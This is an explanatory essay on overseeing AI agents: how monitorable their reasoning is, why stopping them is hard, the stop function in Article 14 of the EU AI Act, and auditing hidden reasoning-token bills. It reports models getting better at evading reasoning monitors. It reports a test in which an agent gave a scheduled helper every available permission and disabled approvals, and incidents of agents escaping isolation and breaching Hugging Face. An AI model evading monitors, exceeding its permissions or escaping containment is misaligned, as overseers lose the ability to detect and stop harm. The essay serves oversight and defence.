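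Newer evidence supports this. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's next system card, which says that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) said that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

The decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This stage doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It helped in all three models they tried, each of which had reasoning that had become harder to monitor. The evidence would be more convincing if a provider showed that the method works on a model like Astra without making it less capable.

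### Who gets the benefit of longer reasoning

When longer reasoning helps monitoring, it mostly helps the provider's monitors. OpenAI runs monitors over all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and in its products, and they can read everything. A developer who raises the effort level gives those monitors more to read but still sees at most a summary of the reasoning.

Developers can monitor a model's actions because their own harness runs the tools and can record every request the model makes. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from that record alone. The record is less useful for detecting a model that deliberately does poor work, since sabotage and an honest mistake can produce the same code. In those cases, an outside party needs either the reasoning or an evaluator who has read it.

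### Stopping text, processes and effects

A monitor's alarm is only useful if someone can act on it. With a chatbot that only writes text, pressing stop is usually enough. An agent may already have started something on another machine, and ending its text leaves that running:

| What someone stops | How | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Stop button or output cap | Tool calls that the model has already sent |
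| The agent | The harness ends the loop and refuses further tool calls | Jobs on other machines and scheduled tasks |
| The jobs | The operator cancels each job and withdraws its credentials | The consequences of what the jobs have done |
| The effects | The operator restores backups or reverses payments | Anything that other people have copied or acted on |

One of OpenAI's tests shows how this could go wrong. In a simulation of real work, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it.

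If the user had then closed the conversation, the helper would have kept running every hour. To stop it, someone would have had to know it existed, find the scheduler and have permission to cancel the job. The helper might also have started other jobs.

An operator can prepare for this by having the harness list every job an agent starts. The operator can also give each job a lease, a short-term permission to run that the harness has to keep renewing. With a ten-minute lease, cancelling the agent would end all its jobs within ten minutes, even if nobody remembered them. The system that runs the jobs has to require a lease, since an agent with enough permissions could otherwise start a job without one.

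Stopping a job halfway can cause damage too. A program moving customer records between databases might be stopped after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones. The operator may need to let the current step finish before stopping the job, or restore the previous state afterward.

How quickly people respond also limits what stopping can achieve. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even with that quick response, an agent making one tool call every ten seconds could make up to 108 calls in the 18 minutes before review began.

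OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the replay, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new incident.

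A stop function works best against harm that takes hours to develop. It does little about an email the agent has already sent or a file it has made public. Classifier halts have the same limit, because they end an answer without cancelling what earlier tool calls have started. The harness has to require approval before actions like sending an email or making a file public.

### The stop function in Article 14

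Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state." Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

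The reference to a safe state matters for agents because a button that stopped the text generation but left an hourly helper running would be hard to defend under it. But the article doesn't define a safe state for software that starts jobs on other companies' machines, and it's unclear whether the ability to reverse an output implies a duty to undo everything that followed from it.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because it is powerful, but a tool built on it to rank job applicants normally is. The company that builds the tool may then have a provider's duties even though it controls only the harness.

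These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Until then, a company that wants a proper stop function in a hiring tool has to ask for one in its contract or build it.

Regulators can check a stop function more easily than most settings. They can start an agent on a harmless job, press the stop button and see whether the job ends. This gives a clear result, whereas testing compliance with companion-chatbot laws requires an inspector to judge whether a user seemed distressed. The stop test covers only the kinds of job the inspector tries, so those should include scheduled tasks and jobs that start other jobs.

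### Checking that hidden reasoning took place

An outsider who can't read a model's reasoning may also want to know whether it happened at all. Paying customers have this problem, and so do evaluators, who use the provider's token counts to describe how much work the model did.

The fingerprint audit proposed in *CoIn* uses a hash tree, a standard way to commit to a long list without revealing it:

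1. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and then into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code remains. It gives that code to the auditor.
3. The auditor picks a position in the list. The provider reveals the fingerprint there and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final code.
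4. If the result matches, the fingerprint was in the list when the provider made the commitment.

For 4,096 tokens, the auditor needs only 12 other hashes for each check, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The tree doesn't distinguish real reasoning from filler, so the system also compares fingerprints with the question and answer to judge whether the hidden text is relevant.

The reported detection rate of up to 94.7% doesn't measure how often the audit would wrongly flag an honest provider. Suppose 1% of 10,000 bills are inflated and the audit wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would catch about 95 of the 100 inflated bills but also flag 495 honest ones, so 84% of the flagged bills would be honest. An auditor would need a much lower false-alarm rate or repeated evidence against the same provider.

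The audit also relies on fingerprints that the provider supplies. *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that a dishonest provider could inflate counts by 1,469% on average without CoIn detecting it, and that another audit method allowed 51% inflation even with the full reasoning visible. At 1,469%, a customer who used 1,000 tokens would pay for 15,690. The 94.7% figure therefore applies to particular kinds of cheating and is weak evidence of how the audit would perform against a provider that has studied it.

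*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* predicts how long the reasoning should have been, without relying on the provider's fingerprints. Single predictions are weak evidence because lengths vary so much. Suppose the predicted median is 4,000 tokens and lengths are lognormal with a $\sigma$ of 0.8. An honest provider would then bill for more than 10,000 tokens about 13% of the time.

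Averaging over 100 responses reduces the standard error of the average log length to $0.8/\sqrt{100} = 0.08$. If the provider inflates every count by 20%, the average rises by $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$, or 2.3 standard errors, which would be suspicious. But averaging doesn't remove bias in the predictor. If the predictor underestimates length by 17% on legal questions, an honest provider would look as if it had inflated those bills by 20%. An honest provider could also look suspicious after a model update that made the reasoning longer.

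*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* points out that agent providers could also inflate the number of hidden calls. Developers who run their own harness can count the calls, so this is mainly a risk when the provider runs the whole agent.

Evaluators with access to the raw reasoning can count its tokens directly. A regulator could require providers to keep those records and let an auditor choose which ones to inspect, ideally after the provider has sent the bill. The auditor would still need access to the provider's systems to check that the records came from the model and weren't written afterwards.

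Even without an audit, developers can limit how much they can be overbilled. The output cap includes reasoning, so a developer could tell if a provider billed for more output tokens than the cap allowed. A developer who sends 1,000 requests capped at 10,000 tokens each can't owe for more than 10 million output tokens. Below that limit, they still have to trust the provider's count.
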